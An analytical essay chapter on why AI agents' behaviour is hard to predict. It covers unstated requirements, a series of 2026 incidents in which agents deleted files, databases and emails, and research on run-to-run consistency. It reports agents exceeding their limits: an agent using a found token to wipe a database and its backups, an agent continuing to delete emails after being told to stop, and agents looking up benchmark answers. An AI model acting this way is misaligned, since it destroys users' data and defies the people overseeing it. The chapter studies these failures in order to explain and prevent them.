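People may also read sense into a response that has none. Suchman describes an experiment in which Garfinkel had students put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to a counsellor in another room. The counsellor answered at random, but the students found consistent advice in the replies. When one answer seemed to contradict an earlier one, some decided that the counsellor had learned more in between and changed his mind. A user reading an agent's log might likewise find a reason for every step, including steps taken for no good reason.

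### When the guess is usually right

The best reply to the argument is that the unstated requirements are mostly common sense, and that language models have learned much of it. Their training text includes laundry advice and complaints about lost photos. A language model asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building would be very unlikely to suggest blowing it up. Current agents are therefore quite unlike the literal-minded machine of the thought experiments, and users can often assume that an agent will do the sensible thing.

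Yang and colleagues measured how far this assumption holds in three jobs that companies give to language models: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each job they collected 20 plausible requirements from existing prompts, brainstorming and an analysis of errors, and kept those that at least one of three human annotators thought important. Each prompt they wrote stated ten of the 20 and left out the rest. Short programs or a second language model then checked the outputs against all 20 requirements. In a sample, the model's results agreed with human judgement 95.6% of the time.

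The three models were Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, from 2024 and early 2025. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, which the researchers counted as guessing it. The checks were wrong more than 2% of the time, so the exact share is uncertain. On average, accuracy on a requirement fell by 22.6% when the prompt didn't state it, which implies that the models still met unstated requirements more often than not. The strongest of the three, o3-mini, guessed 44.7%, and newer models probably guess more.

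The reply is largely right about the typical case but less helpful about the exceptions, which are harder to foresee when an agent usually guesses correctly. A machine that did only what its instructions stated would fail often, but its user would soon learn that it does nothing they leave unsaid. The user of an agent that nearly always guesses correctly learns to leave things out and not to check.

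A small calculation shows how much can hide behind good guesses. Suppose an acceptable result depends on 20 unstated requirements, and the agent meets each of them 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all of them is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

so a third of the runs miss something. By the researchers' standard the agent has guessed every requirement, yet its user gets a flawed result one time in three, and any particular requirement is missed only once in 50 runs. In practice, misses probably cluster in difficult tasks, which would leave more of the other runs flawless. The agent is still much better than one that ignores everything unstated. What the user loses is the ability to say which requirement will go wrong.

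Some of the misses follow a pattern. Models guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as putting a summary at the beginning, but only 22.9% of *conditional* requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances. For example, a travel adviser should mention visas if the trip is abroad and warn about the weather if it is likely to be bad. A user who knows this pattern can worry less about format and more about special cases. But people also tend to forget special cases, and the travellers who most need a reminder about visas are those who wouldn't think to ask for one.

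The guesses also varied with things that had nothing to do with the unstated requirement. Across prompts that stated different sets of other requirements, accuracy on an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9%, more than twice the figure for stated ones. When the researchers controlled for conflicts between requirements, the contrast was sharper, at 7.9% against 0.8%. (Rewording a request without changing its meaning is a separate source of variation.)

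Updates to the model had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama. Accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for output that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version. A user might have relied on easily skimmed output for months without knowing that it was specific to one version.

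The comparison with the train driver fails here because an AI agent can change slightly overnight. People predict how a colleague will fill a gap in an instruction partly because they know the colleague, who stays much the same from day to day.

Yang and colleagues consider underspecification less serious for ordinary users than for developers, because an ordinary user needs only one satisfactory answer and can keep trying until they get one. That is reasonable for written answers, which their main experiments used, but not for actions that can't be undone.

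### Longer instructions

Experienced users write more for an AI than for a person. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals at their own institution, all heavy users of AI tools, to choose a project that would take a few months. Each participant wrote one description of the project for a new human colleague and another for an AI with the latest models. They had 20 minutes for each, and the order was balanced across participants. The descriptions averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 for the colleague.

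The instructions written for humans mostly set out a goal and left room to explore. In the instructions for AI, every participant prescribed what the output should contain, and many added sources to consult or points at which the AI had to stop and report. One participant, planning a home renovation, named the city departments whose rules the AI should read. Another worried that an AI told only to "use a database" would choose Postgres, which is powerful but takes a lot of upkeep. This participant thought a human colleague would understand that the project needed something easier to maintain, such as Firebase.

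Participants said they added the extra detail because AI follows the letter of an instruction and misses its spirit. No AI carried out any of the projects, so the study didn't test this belief. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that it is partly out of date. Participants may have spent some of their effort on formatting, which models often handle well without being told. Developers also seem to misjudge what models need to be told, since models met 65.2% of the requirements that Yang and colleagues took from existing prompts even when the prompt left them out.

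Petridis and colleagues also report that participants felt both descriptions were complete, although one was about half as long as the other and even 346 words is very little for months of work. People can evidently feel they have said everything when they have left out a great deal. The participant who worried about Postgres could guard against it because he had thought of it, but writing a longer description doesn't help with requirements that never occur to the writer.

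Stated requirements also interfere with each other. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. At 85%, a model misses almost three of the 19. Some requirements conflicted, such as a demand for skimmable text and other rules about format. Accuracy on others fell without any obvious conflict: GPT-4o's accuracy on "use analogies and examples" dropped by 81.3%. These failures limit how much a user can gain by adding more requirements.

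Choosing which requirements to state may help more than writing a longer prompt. In one test, Yang and colleagues used a website-building prompt shared among users of Cursor, a programming agent. The results met 44.1% of the requirements. OpenAI's prompt-improvement tool made the prompt nearly three times as long and raised the figure to 50.4%. A program that searched for the best set of requirements to state made the original prompt 72% shorter and still raised the figure from 44.1% to 47.4%. The best result, 53.5%, came from a method that rewrote the prompt using feedback on every requirement, which made it about 50% longer than the original. The test used a single prompt, so the exact ranking may not hold for others.

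Both of the researchers' own methods started from a list of requirements and an automatic check for each one. Someone who wants a folder sorted has neither, and to write the list they would first have to think of everything their instruction left out.

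## Failures behind a clear instruction

In September 2026, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer told Claude Code to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The agent deleted 48,218 of the originals in under two minutes. Better wording probably wouldn't have saved them, because the problem was how the folders on his disk were connected.

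Several losses like this made the news in 2026. Journalists pick them because they are dramatic, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. They are more useful for identifying which hidden parts can make a clear request fail, and who could have known about those parts.

### The test copy and the live files

The developer's software analysed historical data on stock options. He gave the agent eleven repair jobs, and ten went smoothly. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project where the agent could test repairs without changing the live files.

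Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the most detailed sequence of events. The project had a script for refreshing the mirror, but the agent found that the script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy. Deleting the old copy was reasonable, since a fresh one had to replace it.

The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 *junctions*. A junction is a Windows folder that looks like any other but leads to a folder elsewhere on the disk. These led to the live project, so deleting files "inside" them would delete the originals.

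According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent's Python script was supposed to avoid following symbolic links, which point from one place on a disk to another. Junctions do this too, but they aren't symbolic links, so the precaution didn't cover them. The script followed the junctions and deleted what it found on the other side, leaving the junctions themselves in place. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, 7,332 from the mirror and 48,218 from the live project.

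The developer used Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files, but Git keeps that history in a hidden folder inside the project, and the script reached that folder too. Afterwards Git could still list 7,221 file paths but could not restore their contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server.

After the script finished, the agent wrote, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." It had no chance to notice the mistake earlier because the script ran as a single step in its loop, deleting about 540 files a second, and the agent saw the result only after the last file was gone.

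All of this comes from the developer's own analysis in a since-deleted Reddit post. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* also presents it as one developer's claim. The mechanism is at least plausible, because junctions do work this way.

The developer evidently foresaw the general danger, since he told the agent to leave the originals alone. To foresee this accident, he would have needed to know that the mirror contained junctions, that the existing script would fail, that the agent would write a replacement, and that the replacement would guard against the wrong kind of link. He could have looked up the junctions, but the replacement script didn't exist until the run was under way. The agent was better placed, since it could have inspected the mirror before deleting anything.

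Anthropic had some warning about accidents of this kind. cc-safe-setup, a safety add-on for Claude Code, lists data losses that users have reported to Anthropic, including the loss of an entire user directory through a junction. That report has a lower number in Anthropic's public tracker than one from April 2026, so it probably reached the company at least five months before the September case. In May, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published *CVE-2026-44470* (2026), which describes a security hole in Anthropic's Windows app. Part of the app created files in a folder without first checking whether it was a real directory or a junction. The entry classes this as "link following", a standard category of software weakness. An attacker would have had to exploit the hole deliberately, and Anthropic fixed it, but it involved the same confusion between junctions and real directories.

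### Other losses in 2026

In February, Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to "organize" his wife's desktop. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, reports that it deleted a folder with fifteen years of family photos. "Organize" is vague, but no sensible reading of it includes permanently deleting the photos. According to a message that Davidov published, the agent's script ran a delete command on what it took to be a separate, empty folder. The message doesn't include a reason for the mistake. The agent might have misread a list of files, or the computer might have treated "Photos" and "photos" as the same name. Davidov might have expected an untidy result, but he had no particular reason to expect the deletion. After phoning Apple, he recovered the photos with an iCloud feature.

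In the same month, Summer Yue, who researches AI safety at Meta, gave OpenClaw access to her Gmail account. The agent had worked as intended when she tried it on a small test inbox, but in her real inbox it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and carried on when she told it to stop. TechRadar's second-hand account gives no cause. The real inbox, unlike the test inbox, may have filled the context window, and compaction may then have dropped some of her instructions. The failure happened despite her trial and her knowledge of how agents go wrong, which few users could match.

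PocketOS, which runs reservations and payments for car rental firms, lost its live database in April. Its founder, Jer Crane, had given a routine task to an agent in Cursor that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. TheBlaze's *Rogue AI's sudden disobedience wipes companies' data* retells his account. The agent came across login details that didn't match and looked for a way round the problem. It found an access token, which works like a password for software, and used it to delete the database from the company's cloud service, along with the backups stored there. PocketOS hadn't realised the token gave access to so much. It could have found out by checking the token, and the cloud provider presumably knew what its own tokens allowed.

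When asked why it had done this, the agent listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Crane wrote that these rules matched both Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes his conclusion that "Both safeguards failed simultaneously." Both were sentences in a prompt, which can make an action less likely but don't stop a token from working.

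TheBlaze also describes a loss at DataTalks.Club, an online community for machine-learning engineers. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website when he noticed that the file tracking the site's cloud resources was missing. He supplied the file and expected the agent to use it to repair the move. Instead the agent announced, "I will do a terraform destroy," and deleted everything the file tracked. The announcement was a warning of sorts, but only a reader who knew the command and knew what the new file allowed the agent to delete could have acted on it.

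In August, Sebastien Guillemot lost most of his home directory during a test of a script that was supposed to delete files safely. His agents kept leaving junk in a folder for temporary files, so he asked Claude Fable for a script to clean up after them. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Fable began a safety review of the script with a second copy of itself. Anthropic's scaffold flagged the work as risky and switched models, first to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8.

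Opus 4.8 tested whether the safeguard would treat the home directory as dangerous to delete, and the safeguard passed. But the test's code used the same variable name for the folder being tested and the folder to remove afterwards, so the cleanup deleted the home directory. Guillemot stopped it too late, though he later recovered most of his data from various records.

The direct cause was the reused name. Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch of model contributed, because Fable is better at programming and might have caught the mistake. That's reasonable speculation, but testing it would mean giving both models the same job many times. Either way, the switch made the agent's behavior harder to predict, because Guillemot's experience with Fable was a poorer guide to the model that finished the work.

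In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message that the agent had deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes "by accident", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The agent had also found one wrong page reference but hadn't corrected it. Baude restored the files from Dropbox. He later clarified that he had never asked Claude to reorganise his files, the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports.

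Nobody has established why the agent deleted the files. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, points out that Baude hasn't said which model he used or how it reached his files. The cause could be a misread instruction, a bug in a tool, or overly broad permissions. Tom's Hardware treats the deletion as an accident rather than misplaced initiative, but the main evidence for that is the agent's own message.

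When Baude swore at it, the agent replied that it had deleted the files "through my own carelessness". A language model can write a convincing confession whatever went wrong, especially in reply to someone who is angry or wants an explanation, so neither this reply nor the list of broken rules in the PocketOS case is evidence of the cause. If a confession names a command, someone can look for it in the log, but there is no similar record for checking whether the agent was careless.

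### Sorting the causes

The hidden parts fall into five groups: the agent's working environment, its permissions, context it had lost, a change of model, and faulty code it generated. Most of the losses involved more than one of these.

| Loss | Environment | Permissions | Lost context | Changed model | Generated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live files, September | Junctions in the test copy | Could delete outside the copy | – | – | Script didn't guard against junctions |
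| Family photos, February | – | Could delete permanently | – | – | Deleted the wrong folder (agent's account) |
| Inbox, February | Real inbox instead of a small test one | Could delete emails in bulk | Possible, unconfirmed | – | – |
| PocketOS, April | Live and test systems not fully separate (agent's account) | Token with a wide reach | – | – | – |
| DataTalks.Club | Tracking file added partway through | Could delete cloud resources | – | – | – |
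| Home directory, August | – | Could delete the home directory | – | Yes, effect unproven | Reused variable name |
| Lecture notes, November | Unknown | Could delete the syllabus | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The permissions column is the only one with an entry in every row. That's partly inevitable, since an agent can't delete something without the power to do so. But in nearly every case the agent also had more permissions than the task required. Updating page numbers doesn't require the power to delete a syllabus, and testing a safeguard doesn't require access to the real folder it protects.

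Generated code is an unusual hidden part because the agent writes it during the run, so nobody could have inspected the faulty scripts when the user typed the request. The scripts also explain why the losses were so large. An agent that deleted files one at a time through its tools would have had thousands of chances to notice that something was wrong.

### Normal accidents and leaky abstractions

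Writing after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In these systems, the parts interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily see. The parts are also *tightly coupled*: one event leads quickly to the next, leaving no time to intervene. Several small faults, each harmless alone, can then combine into a disaster. Perrow contrasted this with the ordinary accident, in which one part breaks with obvious consequences.

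The September case fits well. Junctions are useful, replacing an old script is normal, and Git works well with its history inside the project, but together they destroyed the work and its history in 103 seconds. The files and their history were stored in the same place, so a single event could destroy both, which is the sort of weakness Perrow looked for. PocketOS had the same weakness, because the token that deleted the database also gave access to its backups.

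Perrow also warned that safety devices can cause accidents, because each one adds parts and therefore new interactions. Guillemot lost his home directory when a model that one safeguard had brought in ran a test of another.

Other losses look more like ordinary accidents. In December 2025, Willison recorded that Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac. The whole loss came from one wrong item in the delete command, which listed three project folders and then `~/`, the user's entire home directory. Guillemot's reused variable name was a nearly as simple mistake, though the steps that led to it were elaborate.

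Perrow thought society should abandon nuclear power because nobody could make it safe enough at a reasonable cost. His pessimism doesn't apply to files, because loosening the coupling around a folder costs much less. Dropbox did this for Baude by keeping old versions that the agent hadn't destroyed.

The programmer Joel Spolsky explained such surprises differently in his essay *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002). An abstraction is a simple picture that lets people use something complicated without knowing the details. For example, a program can treat files on a distant computer as if they were on the local disk. This works until the network fails, and then the program has a problem that local files never cause. Spolsky's law is that every non-trivial abstraction leaks in this way to some degree.

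A junction makes a folder in one location appear to be in another. Reading files through it works the same as in an ordinary folder, and the difference shows only when something like the September script deletes them.

In *Agent ran rmdir /s /q on Windows and deleted user profile data*, a Cursor user describes asking the agent to remove a single subfolder and losing much of their user profile, including the desktop and documents. A reply in Cursor's name to a similar report, *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, explains how this can happen. The agent's command passes from one command-line program to another. Each program follows its own rules correctly, but the two interpret quotation marks and backslashes differently, so the name of one folder can turn into the name of the whole drive. The command also contains an option that turns off the confirmation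 prompt.

Spolsky's idea doesn't explain every failure. The PocketOS token had broader permissions than its owner thought, and calling that a leaky abstraction adds little to saying that nobody had checked. The idea is most useful for what it implies about users. Spolsky observed that abstractions save people time working but not time learning, because someone has to understand the details when an abstraction leaks. Agents that take plain language are appealing because users don't have to learn those details. Someone who has never heard of junctions gets the full benefit of the agent on most days, but can't recognise when junctions matter.

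### Foreseeing the kind and foreseeing the instance

By September 2026, it was easy to predict that some agent would delete files outside the folder it was cleaning. Besides the Mac case, *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a blog post by the software company Docker, cites an October 2025 report to Anthropic that Claude Code had started deleting from the top of a computer's file system. Cursor also knew about its Windows problem. In a reply to *Cursor wiped out my hard disk*, the company said it had received a few similar reports in the previous weeks.

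This was foresight about a *kind* of accident. Foreseeing an *instance* means knowing that it will happen to this user, on this task. The kind can be far easier to predict than the instance, even when everyone has the same information. As a made-up example, suppose that one session in 100,000 ends with a wiped drive, and that a company's customers run a million sessions a week. The company can expect about ten wiped drives a week and be almost certain of at least one, but each customer's best forecast is still a 99.999% chance that their next session won't wipe the drive.

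Knowing the kind of failure is a poor guide to which tasks are dangerous here, unlike in the earlier example of two agents, where the trouble with dates identified them. Someone who had read about every previous deletion might sensibly stop asking agents to clean up folders. That rule would have protected Guillemot, but not Baude, who asked about page numbers, or Crane, whose task had nothing to do with deletion. In the last two cases, the agent introduced the dangerous step itself.

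It is more useful to predict the worst an agent could do with its access, which a user can sometimes do without foreseeing how it would happen. If Baude had given the agent access only to the old notes, he might still have lost them, but not his current syllabus. Cross recommends this kind of limit, enforced by the file system rather than the prompt.

Users still need some knowledge to work out the worst case. PocketOS was wrong about what its token could do. Antipov adds that Claude Code's built-in *sandbox*, which restricts the files that commands can reach, works on Windows only with WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows. A Windows user without WSL2 who has heard that the product includes a sandbox could easily assume they have one.

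### The dispute over blame

Many commenters blamed the users. TechRadar quotes an automatic summary of the Reddit discussion that called the September loss "a major skill issue" and said a project of 48,000 files should have had a remote copy. Tom's Hardware readers also blamed Guillemot, and one wrote that the agent's deletion was really bad but that having no recoverable backup was "inexcusable". After Baude's post, a commenter in NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* asked why clever people give agents access to anything valuable.

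Backups protect against accidents whether or not anyone could have foreseen them, just as they protect against disk failure and laptop theft. Professional programmers know this, so the criticism has some force against the developers who lost their work in August and September.

"Keep backups" is less simple than it sounds, though. The September developer had a version history, but a version history can be deleted together with the files. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) therefore distinguishes a local Git repository from an independent copy. PocketOS had backups as well. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* warns that an agent with the password to a cloud account can delete the backups there, and advises readers to keep some offline. So the user has to know what the agent can reach and keep a copy somewhere else. Backups also can't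 undo some actions, such as sending an email.

The opposing view is that the product creates the problem by inviting people who don't know the hazard exists. While a command line at least looks like a tool for experts, Cowork accepts the word "organize" from anyone, and its user may never have heard of the delete command it can run. Davidov, a developer, concluded that the technology was "not ready to go mainstream" and advised people to keep it away from anything hard to repair. In *Cursor Deleted my D Drive*, a discussion among Cursor's customers, one customer argues that users should be able to rely on the product's protection against deleting files. Another post is from someone whose latest backup was six weeks old.

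This view is right that Cursor knew a particular combination of Windows programs could wipe a drive, and that most of its customers didn't. They couldn't have learned this from a general warning that AI makes mistakes, which gives a Windows user no reason to be more careful than a Mac user. One customer in the discussion complained that six days had passed since the company said it was aware of the issue, and asked why it hadn't at least gone back to the previous version.

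## Different results from the same request

A user asks an agent to move a flight to Friday, and it books the wrong day. The user rewrites the request, tries again and gets the right flight. The agent might also have succeeded on a second attempt with the original wording, so this success doesn't show that the wording caused the error.

An agent's result can change when the user repeats a request exactly, and also when the user rewords it without altering its meaning. People easily mistake one kind of change for the other. Suppose an agent books the right flight on 60% of attempts, however the user phrases the request. Of the users who reword the request after one failure, 60% will get the right flight on the next attempt, even though the new wording made no difference. To find out whether the wording mattered, they would have to run each version several times, which isn't practical with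 real bookings.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it then picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical runs.

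Identical requests often produce different results. Rabanser and colleagues attribute part of this variation to the way servers do arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because each small number is lost in rounding, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. The order depends partly on how the processors schedule their work and on how many other customers' requests the server is handling at that moment. Other customers' traffic can therefore slightly change the probabilities the model uses to choose its response.

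These differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. But once the model has produced a different word, everything after it builds on that word. In an agent's loop, the word may be a search term that brings back different web pages, which then go into the prompt for the next step. Random sampling often adds variation too, since companies don't let customers set the temperature of *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

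An agent given the same request twice draws from the same probabilities each time, but rewording the request changes those probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an agent that understands "Friday morning" but not "Friday AM". A user could learn to avoid "Friday AM" because it would repeatedly cause trouble, but could learn nothing similar from a rounding difference on a busy server.

### At least once, or every time

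Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs of a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all $k$ succeed. *pass@k* suits programming, where tests can identify a version that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced *pass^k* for tasks an agent must get right every time.

If each run succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

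$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is $1 - 0.1^5 = 99.999\%$, while the chance that all five succeed is $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$. Someone who wants one good logo out of five drafts can rely on this agent, but having it pay five invoices carries a 41% chance of at least one mistake.

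The calculation assumes that every task has the same 90% chance of succeeding. If the agent always solves the same 90 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other ten, like the agent that couldn't handle dates, both measures are 90%. The gap between the measures therefore reflects how much each task's outcome varies from run to run.

Agents can solve some tasks reliably and others only in some runs. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts that in 2024, GPT-4o solved 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single run but only 25% in all of eight runs. If its chance of solving each task had been 61%, it would have solved only about 2% ($0.61^8$) in all eight. It must therefore have been nearly certain to solve some of the tasks.

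*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for newer models over 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, solved 44 tasks in every run and 77 in none. It solved the other 386, about three-quarters of the total, in some runs but not others. Kimi-K3 solved the largest share of tasks at least once (pass@20), at 93.9%, but solved only 17.6% in all 20 runs (pass^20). Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 46.9%, although GPT-6 Astra ranked only fifth on single runs, at 58.3%.

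If an agent succeeds at a task once, the chance that its next nineteen runs of the same task will also succeed is pass^20 divided by the single-run success rate. This is about 80% for GPT-6 Astra and 25% for GPT-5.2. Both figures are slightly too high because the benchmark uses the observed success rate on a task as the true rate. A successful trial is therefore good evidence that GPT-6 Astra will keep succeeding but poor evidence that GPT-5.2 will, and users cannot tell from the trial alone which kind of agent they have.

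Both measures are averages over tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that pass^k doesn't capture how reliability changes on individual tasks. An update could make an agent more reliable with expense claims and less reliable with calendars without changing its pass^k.

### A score for consistency

Rabanser and colleagues use a measure called *outcome consistency*, which counts steady failure as consistent. They run each of $n$ tasks several times and calculate the success rates $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Then

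$$\text{outcome consistency} = \frac{(2p_1-1)^2 + \dots + (2p_n-1)^2}{n}$$

A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A task solved in four of five runs has a success rate of 0.8 and scores $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$. A task solved in three of five runs scores 0.04.

Consistency figures from the study's earlier preprint are too low. According to the team's online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the original formula overestimated the spread between runs, so it gave 0 to every task with a mixed outcome. The corrected formula slightly overestimates consistency when there are few runs. An agent whose results were all coin flips would average 0.2 over five runs, because five flips never split evenly and are often lopsided.

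### Fifteen models over 24 months

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One of its two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and combine several steps. In the other, τ-bench, the agents served simulated airline customers. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

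Each agent attempted each task five times. GPT-4o then wrote five paraphrases of every task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In further runs, the researchers injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls, or renamed data fields and changed date formats.

Accuracy rose considerably over the 24 months, but overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score, rose only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Two OpenAI models released four months apart show the contrast:

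| | GAIA: GPT-5.2 | GAIA: GPT-5.5 | τ-bench: GPT-5.2 | τ-bench: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to wording | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The GAIA figures are from Princeton's *Benchmark* page, and the τ-bench figures are from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its counterpart for GPT-5.2.

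On GAIA, accuracy almost doubled while outcome consistency hardly changed. A consistency of 0.60 over five runs means that between about 42% and 63% of the questions were answered correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. The newer model is clearly more useful, but its users can hardly predict any better whether a particular question will get the same result next time.

High consistency can come from failing nearly every time, as it did for the least accurate of the 15 agents on GAIA. That agent got 12.9% of answers right and scored 0.84 for consistency, the same as the most accurate agent, which got 79.2% right.

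The agents' actions varied as well as their results. From run to run, they tended to use a similar mix of actions but in a different order, and on GAIA the amount of computation they used varied a lot. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task, though they didn't test this.

Most agents handled technical faults better than rewording. Averaged over both benchmarks, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, but only two did when the wording changed. Rewording lowered accuracy more on GAIA than on the airline benchmark. An airline agent has few possible actions, so a reworded request usually leads to the same ones. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the request can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps then build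 on the mistake.

The fault test may have been mild. In Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. If the code ran as published, a lasting fault reached the agent in only about 2% of calls.

The wording score can also miss changes in which tasks an agent solves. It is the agent's accuracy on the paraphrases divided by its accuracy on the original tasks, with a maximum of 1. An agent that solved ten tasks in the original wording and ten different ones in the new wording would get a perfect score. GPT-5.5's 1.00 on τ-bench therefore doesn't mean that wording never changed a result. The paraphrases also weren't always equivalent to the originals. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel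 Tower stands, but one of its paraphrases names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city.

Recent models, especially Anthropic's, were noticeably better calibrated when rating their own work. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated or declined on GAIA, where agents became better at judging how often they succeed but not at recognising which answers were wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, cover little of what agents do. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made some agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. The team had to close some loopholes before publishing the final version. Agents could read a folder that contained the GAIA answers, and some had looked the answers up on websites that host copies of the benchmark. Another problem with the overall score is that robustness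 was already close to its maximum for many models and so had little room to rise.

Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection that capable models will be reliable anyway, but only for a perfect agent. Their own formula, however, shows that guaranteed consistency rises gradually with accuracy. An agent with average accuracy $a$ above one half has an outcome consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$. That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Better models will therefore become consistent well before they are perfect, but at 80%, about the best accuracy in the study, an agent can still be very inconsistent.

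They also answer the objection that people don't always want consistency. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would get a perfect consistency score but be useless, so they advise developers to leave out any measure that conflicts with the agent's purpose.

### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

Knowing that results vary doesn't settle how much of an agent's *failure* is random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split errors into a systematic and a random part:

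$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how much individual runs scatter around that average. The researchers use *error-incoherence* to mean the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

For programming tasks, they recorded which software tests the agent's code passed on each run. If the code passes a certain test with probability $p$, the average error is $1-p$, which splits into

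$$1-p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Dividing the last term by the total gives $p$. Over many tests, error-incoherence is therefore the chance that a test that just failed would pass on another run. It is 0 for an agent that always fails on dates and 0.9 for one that fails at random a tenth of the time.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random.

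Difficulty might explain why longer runs had a larger random share, since hard questions take longer. To account for this, the researchers compared runs of the same question or task. The half with longer reasoning or more actions still had a larger random share, although accuracy was similar. But when the models were given a larger reasoning budget, the random share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a symptom rather than the cause, because a run that has already gone wrong can then become long. The study didn't test the mechanism.

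Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and a smaller share of their errors on easy questions was random. On the hardest questions, the random share stayed the same or grew with model size, though this trend was noisy.

Random errors are harder for users to learn than consistent ones. Someone who sees an agent mix up days and months twice can start checking dates. But if an agent fails at random on one task in ten, 59% of users will see it succeed on their first five tasks, and the next failure won't resemble anything they have learned to watch for. Users can eventually learn the failure rate, but estimating a 10% rate to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 runs. Even then, they can't predict which task will fail, and they may draw false lessons, like the traveller who credited the new wording.

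Trying again often fixes random errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. They note that this is impractical for actions in the world, which usually can't be reset. For example, an agent can redraft an email before sending it, but usually can't take it back afterward.

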